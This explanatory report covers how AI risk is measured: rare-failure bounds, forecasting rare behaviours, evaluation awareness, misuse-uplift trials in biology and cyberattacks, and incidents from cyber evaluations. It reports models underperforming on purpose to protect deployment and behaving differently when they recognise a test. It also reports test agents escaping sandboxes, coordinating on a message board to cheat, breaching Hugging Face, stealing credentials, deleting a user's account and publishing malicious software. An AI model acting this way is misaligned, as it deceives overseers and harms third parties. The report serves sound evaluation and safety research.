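The length of the test also raises the scores. An agent with a 5% chance of giving in at each of the 13 stages, including the one before any pressure is applied, would give in at some point 49% of the time.

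The team argues that deadlines and demanding managers are normal features of work, and that its messages are a stress test rather than a jailbreak because they do not adapt to the model's replies. That description fits the messages, but it fits less well a workplace where the only permitted tool never works and the forbidden one is always available. The scores would still be very informative for a company about to give an agent wide permissions on urgent jobs, because the company knows the agent will face some of these conditions.

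### What a clean record shows

Suppose the testers have settled on a set of situations, and the model gets through n of them without a single bad outcome. If the true rate is p and the sessions are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true rate were any higher than this, a clean record would turn up less than 5% of the time. So 10,000 clean sessions bound the rate at about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. To bring the bound down to one in a million, testers would need 3 million clean sessions.

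An agent can easily pass such a test and still be a problem. The agent in the earlier example destroys files that its user wants to keep. It does this in about 3 sessions per 100,000, or 21 if it does more clean-up jobs. A test of 10,000 sessions would include no such incident 74% of the time at the lower rate and 12% of the time at the higher one. Williams and colleagues set about 3 in 100,000 as the lowest rate at which they expected to detect a new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT traffic. The rule gives the same rate for 100,000 conversations.

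The rule assumes that the sessions are independent, but often they are not. In an audit with 2,300 sessions and 1,150 scenarios, each scenario comes up twice on average. If all 2,300 sessions were independent and clean, the bound would be 1.3 per 1,000. If both sessions on a scenario always ended the same way, the second would add no information, and the bound would double to 2.6 per 1,000. Either bound would apply only to situations like those in the audit.

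The 3/n bound also assumes that the grader detects every bad outcome. If it detects only 60% of them, the bound rises to 5/n. False alarms have the opposite effect, making a rare behaviour look more common than it is. If the true rate is 3 in 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags 1 harmless session in 10,000, more than three-quarters of the flagged sessions will be harmless, and somebody has to read them to identify the real cases.

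### Forecasting failures too rare to see

With enough users, a model will produce failures too rare to appear in any test of practical size. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives the example of a billion people running agents continuously, where even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate how often a failure would occur without first observing it.

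The best-known method comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A single reply shows whether the bad behaviour occurred, but not how likely the query was to produce it. The team calls this likelihood the query's elicitation probability, which is h(s) in the formula for P(D). Testers can estimate it by sampling many replies to the same query or, in some cases, by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular answer. It is tiny for most queries and much larger for a few. The team found that the largest value seen so far tends to rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows.

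Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The forecast rests on a straight-line relationship:

−log(−log Q(n)) = c + k × log n

Testers fit c and k to the ten riskiest queries in their sample and extend the line. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies the logarithm of Q(n) by the same factor. In an invented example, the riskiest query in 100 produces the behaviour once in 10,000 tries, and the riskiest in 1,000 produces it once in 1,000 tries. The base-10 logarithm goes from −4 to −3, so the factor is 0.75. The logarithm should then be −2.25 at 10,000 queries, or about 1 try in 180, and about −1.7 at 100,000 queries, or 1 in 50. Testers who sent each of their 1,000 queries once would probably have seen nothing wrong.

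The team first tested this on misuse, using queries that asked for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across the misuse tests, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the scores.

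A second experiment was closer to ordinary use. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business uses to set up a model as, say, a sales or medical assistant. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They then used a small sample of prompts to forecast the highest probability of a bad choice. The forecast was off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 when no prompt in the sample had made the bad choice the likelier one. They also forecast how common prompts that did so would be. Those forecasts were typically off by a factor of about ten, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

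Forecasting to within a factor of ten is good for an event nobody has seen, but it leaves a wide range for a decision. The method also assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones and differ only in number. That assumption fails when people adapt their queries to the model or businesses find new uses for it. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the sample, while real services handle billions. A model's choice between two written options also may not reliably predict what an agent does halfway through a job.

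Later work has mostly tried to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs with less computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. The researchers alter a model so that it misbehaves often, sample its outputs, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the altered model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and the original is 10,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the original's rate is 2 in 100,000. With 500 samples per query, this method found more queries with some risk of harm than ordinary sampling did with 1,000. The estimates could also be used in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, who found that repeated sampling required a lot of computation.

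Importance sampling gives unstable estimates when the original model fails in ways that the altered model rarely does, because a few rare outputs then get very large weights. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* calls this problem under-coverage.

*SCARCE* uses another old engineering technique, which splits a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. A probability of 1 in 100,000 might become five steps of 1 in 10, each easy to measure by itself. This takes roughly 100,000 samples, while plain sampling needs 10 million. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains the agent so that a small set of tasks gives a good forecast of its worst failures on a large set.

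Testers still need to measure ordinary behaviour even when they have clever ways to search for bad behaviour. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that finding one failure is different from estimating its probability. A search may uncover a prompt that no real user would type.

### Separating the tendency from the test

The score on a benchmark depends on its mix of situations, just as P(D) depends on D. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use their curve for propensity to get round this. If a question's lower and upper limits are b₁ and b₂, the chance of success for a model with tendency θ is

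P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

where σ and a mean the same as in the capability curve, and A scales the peak to 1. The second σ turns that curve into a hill. For the earlier question about three bets, the limits on a scale of risk aversion are −3 and 1. A model at either limit picks the best bet about half the time, and one in the middle, at −1, does so almost always.

The acceptable range for the strength of a model's preference, θ, depends on the question. Suppose a model that likes red must choose between a red pot holding $100 and a blue pot holding $101. Even a slight preference for red will cost it a dollar. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference will make it choose red, so the acceptable range is wider. Once every question has its limits, the team finds the value of θ that best explains all of the model's answers. In principle, θ depends only on the model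 and the limits depend only on the question, so testers can use θ to predict the model's behaviour on new questions.

The researchers built four benchmarks, which measured preference between red and blue, attitude to risk, introversion or extraversion, and willingness to make claims about things the model doesn't know. GPT-4.1 set the limits using written descriptions of each level from −3 to +3. The researchers then pushed models from six families in both directions on each trait. The method detected how far each model had shifted and how the shift affected its answers, and a tendency estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks not used in the estimate. However, the tests used multiple-choice questions and deliberately induced tendencies. A tendency in a released agent, such as deleting the wrong files, may be much weaker and harder to place on a scale.

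The questions were deliberately easy so that a model would be unlikely to fail them through lack of skill. In a safety test, lack of skill can look like good behaviour. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* uses the term capability-dependence to mean that a behaviour score depends on what the model can do as well as what it tends to do. The essay classes truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness as highly capability-dependent, and honesty and power-seeking as less so. Greater skill could raise or lower a model's harmlessness score even if its goodwill stayed the same. Any harmful plans it had would work better, which would lower the score, but it might also hide them better, which would raise it.

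In the simplest case, the rate of harm is the rate of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose one agent tries to bypass an access control in 10% of sessions and succeeds in 5% of its attempts, while a newer one tries in 2% of sessions and succeeds in 80% of its attempts. The older agent breaches the control in 0.5% of sessions and the newer one in 1.6%. A test that counts only breaches would make the older agent look better behaved, although it tries five times as often. The older agent's low success rate does limit breaches today, but a better scaffold could quickly raise it.

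Testers can reduce the problem by counting attempts, or by making the bad act easy. *PropensityBench* makes it easy with a dangerous tool that needs no inputs, so even a weak model can use it. The safe tool may require the agent to look up several pieces of information first. Across the twelve models, general capability was almost unrelated to the score under pressure.

### Models that recognise the test

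All these measurements depend on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that a situation looks like a test, and researchers can also find signs of unstated recognition in its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, another page of the outside summary of Anthropic's April system card, reports that analysis of internal activity found Mythos Preview privately considered it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural suite.

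For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic reported how often the model's recognition of a test had shaped its behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Audit scenarios are often contrived, so these figures do not measure how often the model suspects a test in real use.

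They also don't show whether the choices got better or worse. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticised Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The criticism is strong because either direction is possible. A model may behave better when it thinks someone is checking. But *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models may also comply more readily with harmful requests when real consequences seem absent, which makes them look worse in a test than they are. If a model recognises half of its tests, and misbehaves in 2% of those and 10% of the rest, testers will measure 6%. If it never suspects a test in ordinary use, its rate there is 10%. If the two rates were swapped, testers would still measure 6%, but the rate in ordinary use would be 2%.

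Evidence on the size of the effect is thin and seems to be changing. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness had so far had only modest effects on behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a small outside experiment by peralice on a November model, found a much larger effect. The experiment used a task that tempts a model to cheat, and added a line at the start of the prompt saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, differed little (57% against 53%).

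Peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task. Telling a model that it is in a test is also different from letting it work that out. Still, Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated on most of the traps peralice built, but it did exploit flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. That is what one would expect if the model recognised the traps.

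Outside evaluators have run into the same difficulty. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, identified evaluation awareness as its main concern about Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6. Apollo Research found that Meta's Muse Spark named both Apollo and METR in its reasoning and described scenarios as "classic alignment honeypots". The model also deliberately underperformed to protect its chances of deployment.

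Developers can't easily train test awareness away. In a talk published as *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher describes removing every example that mentioned testing from the data for one stage of training, but such mentions increased again in the next stage. Testers can instead suppress the awareness inside the model and rerun the test, which gives some idea of how much it affected the result. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* did this with several open-weight models by finding the internal activity linked to test awareness and steering the models towards or away from it.

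Another approach is to make tests that look like real use. The conversations replayed by Williams and colleagues come from real users, so they contain few of the clues that reveal an artificial scenario. In these conversations, OpenAI's models showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often as in real traffic, and much less often than in traditional tests. Ivanov has written a set of tests for scheming, called LURE, and reports making them indistinguishable from production data. Even if a model sometimes suspects it is being tested, its behaviour in tests is still a fair guide to its behaviour in real use, provided it is suspicious equally often in both.

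Replay works best for a single reply in a chat. An agent keeps checking its surroundings as it works, so an odd response from a simulated file system or website may reveal that it is being tested. OpenAI has tried using simulated tools to replay the work of its internal agents, with promising results. However, its largest forecasting errors for ChatGPT came from the same difficulty in reproducing a model's surroundings.

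## From elicited capability to misuse risk

Suppose testers find that a model produces a working attack in 60% of attempts. The developer still doesn't know how much harm releasing the model would add. That also depends on how many people would try, how often they would succeed without the model, how much the model would improve their chances, how often the safeguards would fail, and how much damage each successful attack would do.

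### The misuse chain

The expected harm that a model adds through misuse is the product of these quantities:

expected added harm = N × f × (p₁ − p₀) × L

N is the number of people who attempt the harm, p₀ is their chance of success without the model, and p₁ is their chance with its full help. The misuse uplift is p₁ − p₀. The safeguards fail for a share f of these people, and L is the average harm from one success.

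In an invented example, 200 people attempt an attack, and the model's full help would raise their success rate from 1% to 3%. Without safeguards, the model would raise the expected number of successes from 2 to 6, adding 4. If the safeguards fail for one person in ten, only 20 people get the help, and the model adds 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 expected successes.

A capability score provides evidence about p₁ but little about the rest of the chain. Even a model with a perfect score adds nothing for an attacker who could have found the same advice in a textbook, or whose real difficulty is buying the materials. N is especially hard to estimate. Police records give some idea of it for common crimes. But so few people have tried to kill on a large scale with a pathogen that an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which would outweigh most improvements in a capability test.

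The acceptable failure rate for safeguards depends on L, the harm from each success. If each success costs its victims $1 million, the 0.4 added successes cost $400,000. If each success kills a million people, the 0.4 added successes mean 400,000 expected deaths.

The averages can also hide a link between skill and safeguard failures. Suppose 20 of the 200 people are skilled, and full help raises their success rate from 5% to 15%, while the rate for the other 180 rises from about 0.6% to 1.7%. The overall rates are still 1% and 3%. But if the 20 people who get past the safeguards are the skilled ones, the model adds 2 successes, five times the 0.4 it would add if those 20 had average success rates.

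A model's availability may also lead more people to attempt the attack. If 100 people try only because the model is available, no safeguards stop them, and 3% succeed, that adds another 3 successes. The whole 3% counts as uplift because these people would have had no chance of success without the model.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Researchers can measure uplift directly by randomly giving some people a model and others only the internet, then counting how many in each group succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The trial recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects.

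The participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The team randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. The trial therefore came close to measuring p₁ − p₀ without the effect of f.

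The five tasks together model the procedure for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus, and measure a quantity of RNA. The virus was relatively safe and could not replicate by itself. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

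The main outcome, which the team had registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI models managed this (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task:

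| Task | Internet and AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was significant either, although cell culture came close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell culture was larger (80% against 63%) and significant (P = 0.025). The group with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The team divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with AI completed each step, except the final step of DNA assembly.

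After seeing how few people had finished, the team fitted a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest reduction and a substantial increase. They concluded that the average uplift was probably modest and that a multiplier above 2.6 was unlikely.

The trial had 153 participants, but its main result is imprecise. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, the upper end corresponds to a success rate of about 17% with AI. The team had chosen the trial's size assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73%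 chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial would have been even less able to detect the uplift in the invented example. That uplift, from 1% to 3%, would triple the number of successful attacks, but a trial would need more than 750 people in each group to detect it with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

Small gains can also compound over a long task. If a model made each of five independent steps 20% more likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be about two and a half times as likely to succeed. Trials that record progress at each step, as this one did, can reveal such gains even when very few people finish the task.

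### The same generation of models on computer-based tasks

A second trial from the same month gave a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that they could do entirely on a computer. The problems ranged from multiple-choice questions to programming, and novices had up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which the team had expert scores.

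Both trials used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4 models, so differences between models are unlikely to explain the gap. The kind of work probably matters more, because a model can do much of a written problem for its user, but a person still has to handle the cells.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial may also have got less from the models than they could have. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the group with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. However, people who used the models more were no more successful at cell culture, so heavier use alone doesn't seem to be enough to improve results.

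### Stronger models and more skilled people

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND reviewed the participants' conversations from the laboratory trial. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reported that the models had often given wrong advice, including the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The trial therefore may not show whether the need for practical skill protects against misuse when the advice is good.

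This considerably weakens the trial as evidence about current models. If bad advice was part of the reason participants failed, better advice should help some of them. Only another laboratory trial could measure how many, because a novice can still spoil a sample while following a correct instruction.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience offers little protection. The trial gives this argument some support, because more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, which the trial's designers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. The low success rates for DNA assembly and virus production are evidence against it, at least for people with eight weeks to learn.

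Some critics also question whether novices are the right people to test. They argue that experts will benefit from a better model first, because they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. By the time a trial shows that novices can complete the work, people with partial training may have been getting dangerous help for a long time. In trials described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhD-level training scored 0.64 on average with AI help and 0.37 with only the internet, although assessors judged none of the plans fully workable. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that agents let expert users test and refine far more designs than before.

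The argument for testing novices is that they are so numerous. Suppose one person in a million would try to cause mass death if they could. A country of 300 million people would have about 300 such people, while its 200,000 biology PhDs would include 0.2 on average. But past attackers have not been a random sample of the public. People with graduate degrees led the biological weapons work of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. A developer therefore needs separate estimates of N and of uplift for skilled and unskilled people, which a single trial of novices can't provide.

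Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk. Their participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made the work easier than a real attack. But they also couldn't ask other people for help, study outside the sessions or use AI tools built for biology, all of which a determined attacker might do. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not enable many beginners to complete this work in eight weeks. It is weak evidence about late-2026 models and almost no evidence about trained biologists.

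### Refusal as a safeguard

The trials mostly concern p₁ − p₀. To estimate f, testers have to find out how often people who want dangerous help can get it from the released model. The most familiar safeguard is refusal. Refusal is a behaviour, but averaging it over a sample of typical requests, as testers do for accidental file deletion, would not give that rate.

A model's average behaviour on ordinary requests is a misleading guide to misuse risk, because an attacker can keep rephrasing a refused request and needs only one useful answer. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, the chance of getting at least one answer is about 10% after ten independent attempts and 63% after 100. Ordinary users have no reason to search for the 1%, so default use reveals very little about how well the model would resist someone who does. To measure misuse risk, testers have to give skilled people time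 and a reason to defeat the safeguards, then report how many succeeded and how much effort it took. An average over ordinary requests is still useful for estimating how often the model refuses people with legitimate needs.

In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse, despite the safeguards. This is a warning about the models of that time, but it isn't an estimate of f, because the figure is self-reported and participants were answering set biology questions, many of which a student might also ask. The safeguards could be much harder to get past for someone requesting help with an actual weapon.

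A hosted service can make repeated attempts risky for the attacker. Suppose that, in the example, the provider also has a 20% chance of closing the account after each refused request, and the attacker can't open another. The attacker then has only about a 5% chance of ever getting an answer. Refusals combined with account monitoring therefore protect much better than the refusal rate alone would suggest. The benefit depends on how easily a banned user can return, so testers have to account for that.

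Developers also combine refusal with filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Suppose determined attackers get past refusal training 50% of the time, a filter 40% of the time and account monitoring 50% of the time. If these failures are independent, all three fail for 10% of attackers, and the model in the earlier example adds 0.4 successes. If the same people tend to get past all three, the combined failure rate could be as high as 40%, and the model would add 1.6 successes. Testing each layer separately can't distinguish these cases, so testers have to attack the whole system.

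Refusal is harder to use against cyberattacks because defenders and attackers often make the same requests. Someone looking for a flaw in a program may intend to repair it or exploit it. Checking who the user is can help when the request reveals little about intent, which is why OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to authorised researchers.

### What hosting changes

The developer of a hosted model can repair its safeguards after someone finds a way past them. Suppose a new weakness lets half of all attackers through for one month, and a repair then cuts the failure rate to 5% for the rest of the year. If attackers are spread evenly over the year, the failure rate f averages about 9%. The developer has to notice the weakness before repairing it, so the estimate depends on monitoring as well as on the strength of the safeguards on release day.

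For an open-weight release, f is close to 1 unless the safeguards are in the parameters and survive retraining. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that users can switch off any filter outside the model and retrain the model to remove its refusals. People have already published thousands of open-weight text models altered to disable safeguards. In the invented example, the added successes rise from 0.4 to 4, and they could rise further because retraining may also increase p₁.

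Casper and colleagues contrast two releases by OpenAI. After an update to the hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A developer also cannot see how people use copies on their own machines, so it may never learn the actual value of f or N.

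A developer can try to build safeguards that survive retraining by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In some experiments, this greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, and the effect held up better when entire scientific fields were left out. Filtering the data to teach a simple tendency such as refusal had a less lasting effect. Restoring missing knowledge takes more work than restoring a willingness to help. However, the method is not dependable. One attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective, and Casper and colleagues expect that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards. The realistic aim is to make that difficult. Casper and colleagues also suggest releasing a model in stages, so that the developer can watch how people use it under limited access before publishing the parameters.

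Open-weight releases have benefits that the misuse chain leaves out, including independent safety research. They also change the baseline for measuring the risk added by later models. If a published model raises attackers' success rate from 1% to 2.5%, a newer one that would raise it to 3% adds only half a percentage point. Among 200 attackers facing no safeguards, that is 1 extra success, compared with 4 if the newer model had come first. Successive developers could each correctly say that their own release added little risk, even as the total risk kept growing.

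### What attackers gained in 2026

Evidence from real cyberattacks became much stronger in the autumn of 2026. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on cyber defence, described attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks" (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). This kind of software directs AI agents through the stages of a break-in, and security teams originally used it to test their own defences. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, and that attackers were combining these frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones.

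According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses that the attackers exploited were new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AI made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. An agent can search a target's systems exhaustively, learn at once from a failed attempt and keep going without rest. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient and to increase the scale of their operations, but not to change their goals much.

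In the misuse chain, much of this gain appears as more attempts. Suppose a criminal group attacks 100 organisations a month and gets into 1% of them. If an agent lets it attack 1,000 for the same money, it will break into ten a month instead of one at the same success rate. The cost per successful break-in is a better guide than a test of only whether a model can find attacks beyond human ability, because that test would miss this increase.

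Agents also seem to reduce how much an attacker has to know. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes Eric Loui of CrowdStrike, a security company tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked for a way in, with hardly any further guidance, and the agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. Loui said that attackers often used old models, and that good supporting software made even a freely available model effective. Testing the newest model with weak supporting software could therefore underestimate what attackers already achieve with an older one.

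The NCSC's account has no control group, and the published reports of it give no count of attacks, so it can't provide a figure for uplift. The agency also noted that current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, so quieter AI-assisted attacks may have gone unnoticed. As recently as 3 November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly discovered flaws. The later report is good evidence that attackers are using AI more and finding it worthwhile, but much weaker evidence about how many additional attacks succeed.

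A week after the NCSC's post, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a much more alarming laboratory result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted way in. The two models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off and cautions that the results do not reflect performance with them on.

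The NCSC responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). This is compatible with its earlier finding that attackers were exploiting nothing new. The November account describes what criminals did with the tools they had, many of them cheap and freely available, while AISI measured what two of the strongest hosted models could do without safeguards. For now, most attackers have access to much less capable tools. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the leading hosted ones by 6 to 12 months. If that gap still holds, attackers could be running a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra on their own machines during 2027, where OpenAI's safeguards would have no effect.

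## From ordinary behaviour to accidental harm

An estimate of misuse starts from the number of people who want to cause harm. An accident needs no such person, so its estimate starts from how much people use the model:

expected accidental harm = sessions × harmful acts per session × average cost per act

The middle factor is default propensity, P(D), which already reflects the released model's safeguards, so the formula needs no separate term for them.

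### How a more reliable agent can do more damage

Suppose an agent makes one destructive error in every 100,000 sessions, and each error costs its user $100. Over a million sessions, it makes ten errors and causes $1,000 of damage. Its successor makes only one error per million sessions, but that error costs $5,000. The new agent does five times as much damage even though it errs a tenth as often. Its error rate would have to fall to one in 5 million sessions to bring the damage back to $1,000 per million sessions.

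Capability affects accidental harm mainly by changing how much damage each error does. People give bigger jobs to an agent that has done small ones well, so a user who let the old agent tidy a folder may let the new one reorganise a company's database. A skilled agent can also get past an obstacle, such as a permission error, that would have stopped a clumsier one before it did any damage. But skill can also reduce the damage, since a skilled agent may notice its mistake and restore the files from a backup. Developers can find out which effect is larger only by recording how much damage accidents do as well as how often they happen.

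The average cost of an error is hard to measure because a few accidents can account for most of it. If 999 errors in 1,000 cost $100 each and one costs $5 million, the average is about $5,100. A developer who had seen only 200 errors would have an 82% chance of having missed the expensive kind, and in that case would estimate the average at $100.

Broader permissions can raise an agent's error rate, because they allow harmful actions that a restricted agent can't take, and they also raise the cost of each error. Suppose 95% of sessions run with restricted access and have one $100 error per 100,000 sessions, while the other 5% run with full access and have ten $10,000 errors per 100,000 sessions. Over a million sessions, errors would be expected to cost $950 in the restricted sessions and $50,000 in the full-access ones. A developer who calculated the average cost per error using each group's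 share of sessions, instead of its share of errors, would estimate a total of about $8,600, roughly a sixth of the true figure.

Autonomy, meaning how long an agent works without anybody checking, affects all three factors. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful act at each step commits about 2 per 100,000 sessions of 20 steps, and about 200 per 100,000 sessions of 2,000 steps. Errors also do more harm when no one is there to interrupt them. The number of sessions may fall, because one long session replaces many short ones, so harmful acts per hour of work are a better measure for comparing an old chatbot with a new agent.

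### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, uses 898 tasks to measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI attributed most of the activity to an internal research model that it had trained for persistence and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

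The agents had to exploit the flaw set in each task. They worked under a short, generic system prompt, without the instructions to stay within bounds that OpenAI gives its Codex agents. OpenAI also ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests and the automatic reviewer that checks an agent's riskier actions. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they escaped the test environment and searched for solutions to their tasks. They ran commands on 41 workers in Hugging Face's live dataset service, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used exposed accounts belonging to users of other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

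METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

The behaviour was more common on hard tasks and in long runs. ExploitGym has 198 tasks (22% of the total) that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely the agent was to probe its surroundings and join in. Assuming a constant error rate per step would therefore underestimate the danger of a long session, at least when the agent is stuck.

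Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also mentions a separate case, which OpenAI described a day before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The company had paused a pre-release model after the model left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. The review found three incidents across six runs. It had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A simpler scan flagged 9.2 million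 of these, which Claude then reviewed, and it found no further cases as severe.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside company, Irregular. Each prompt included a statement that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. None of the prompts set limits on which systems the model could attack. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic applies to its released products.

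| Model | How it treated the real target | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Described it as part of the exercise | Entered an outside system, changed its settings and read one person's private information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Recognised a real company and carried on | Downloaded user data and deleted a user's account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Repeatedly described the internet as simulated | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database |
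| Internal research model | Called it simulated, then recognised a real company and stopped | Entered one company's systems and downloaded files |
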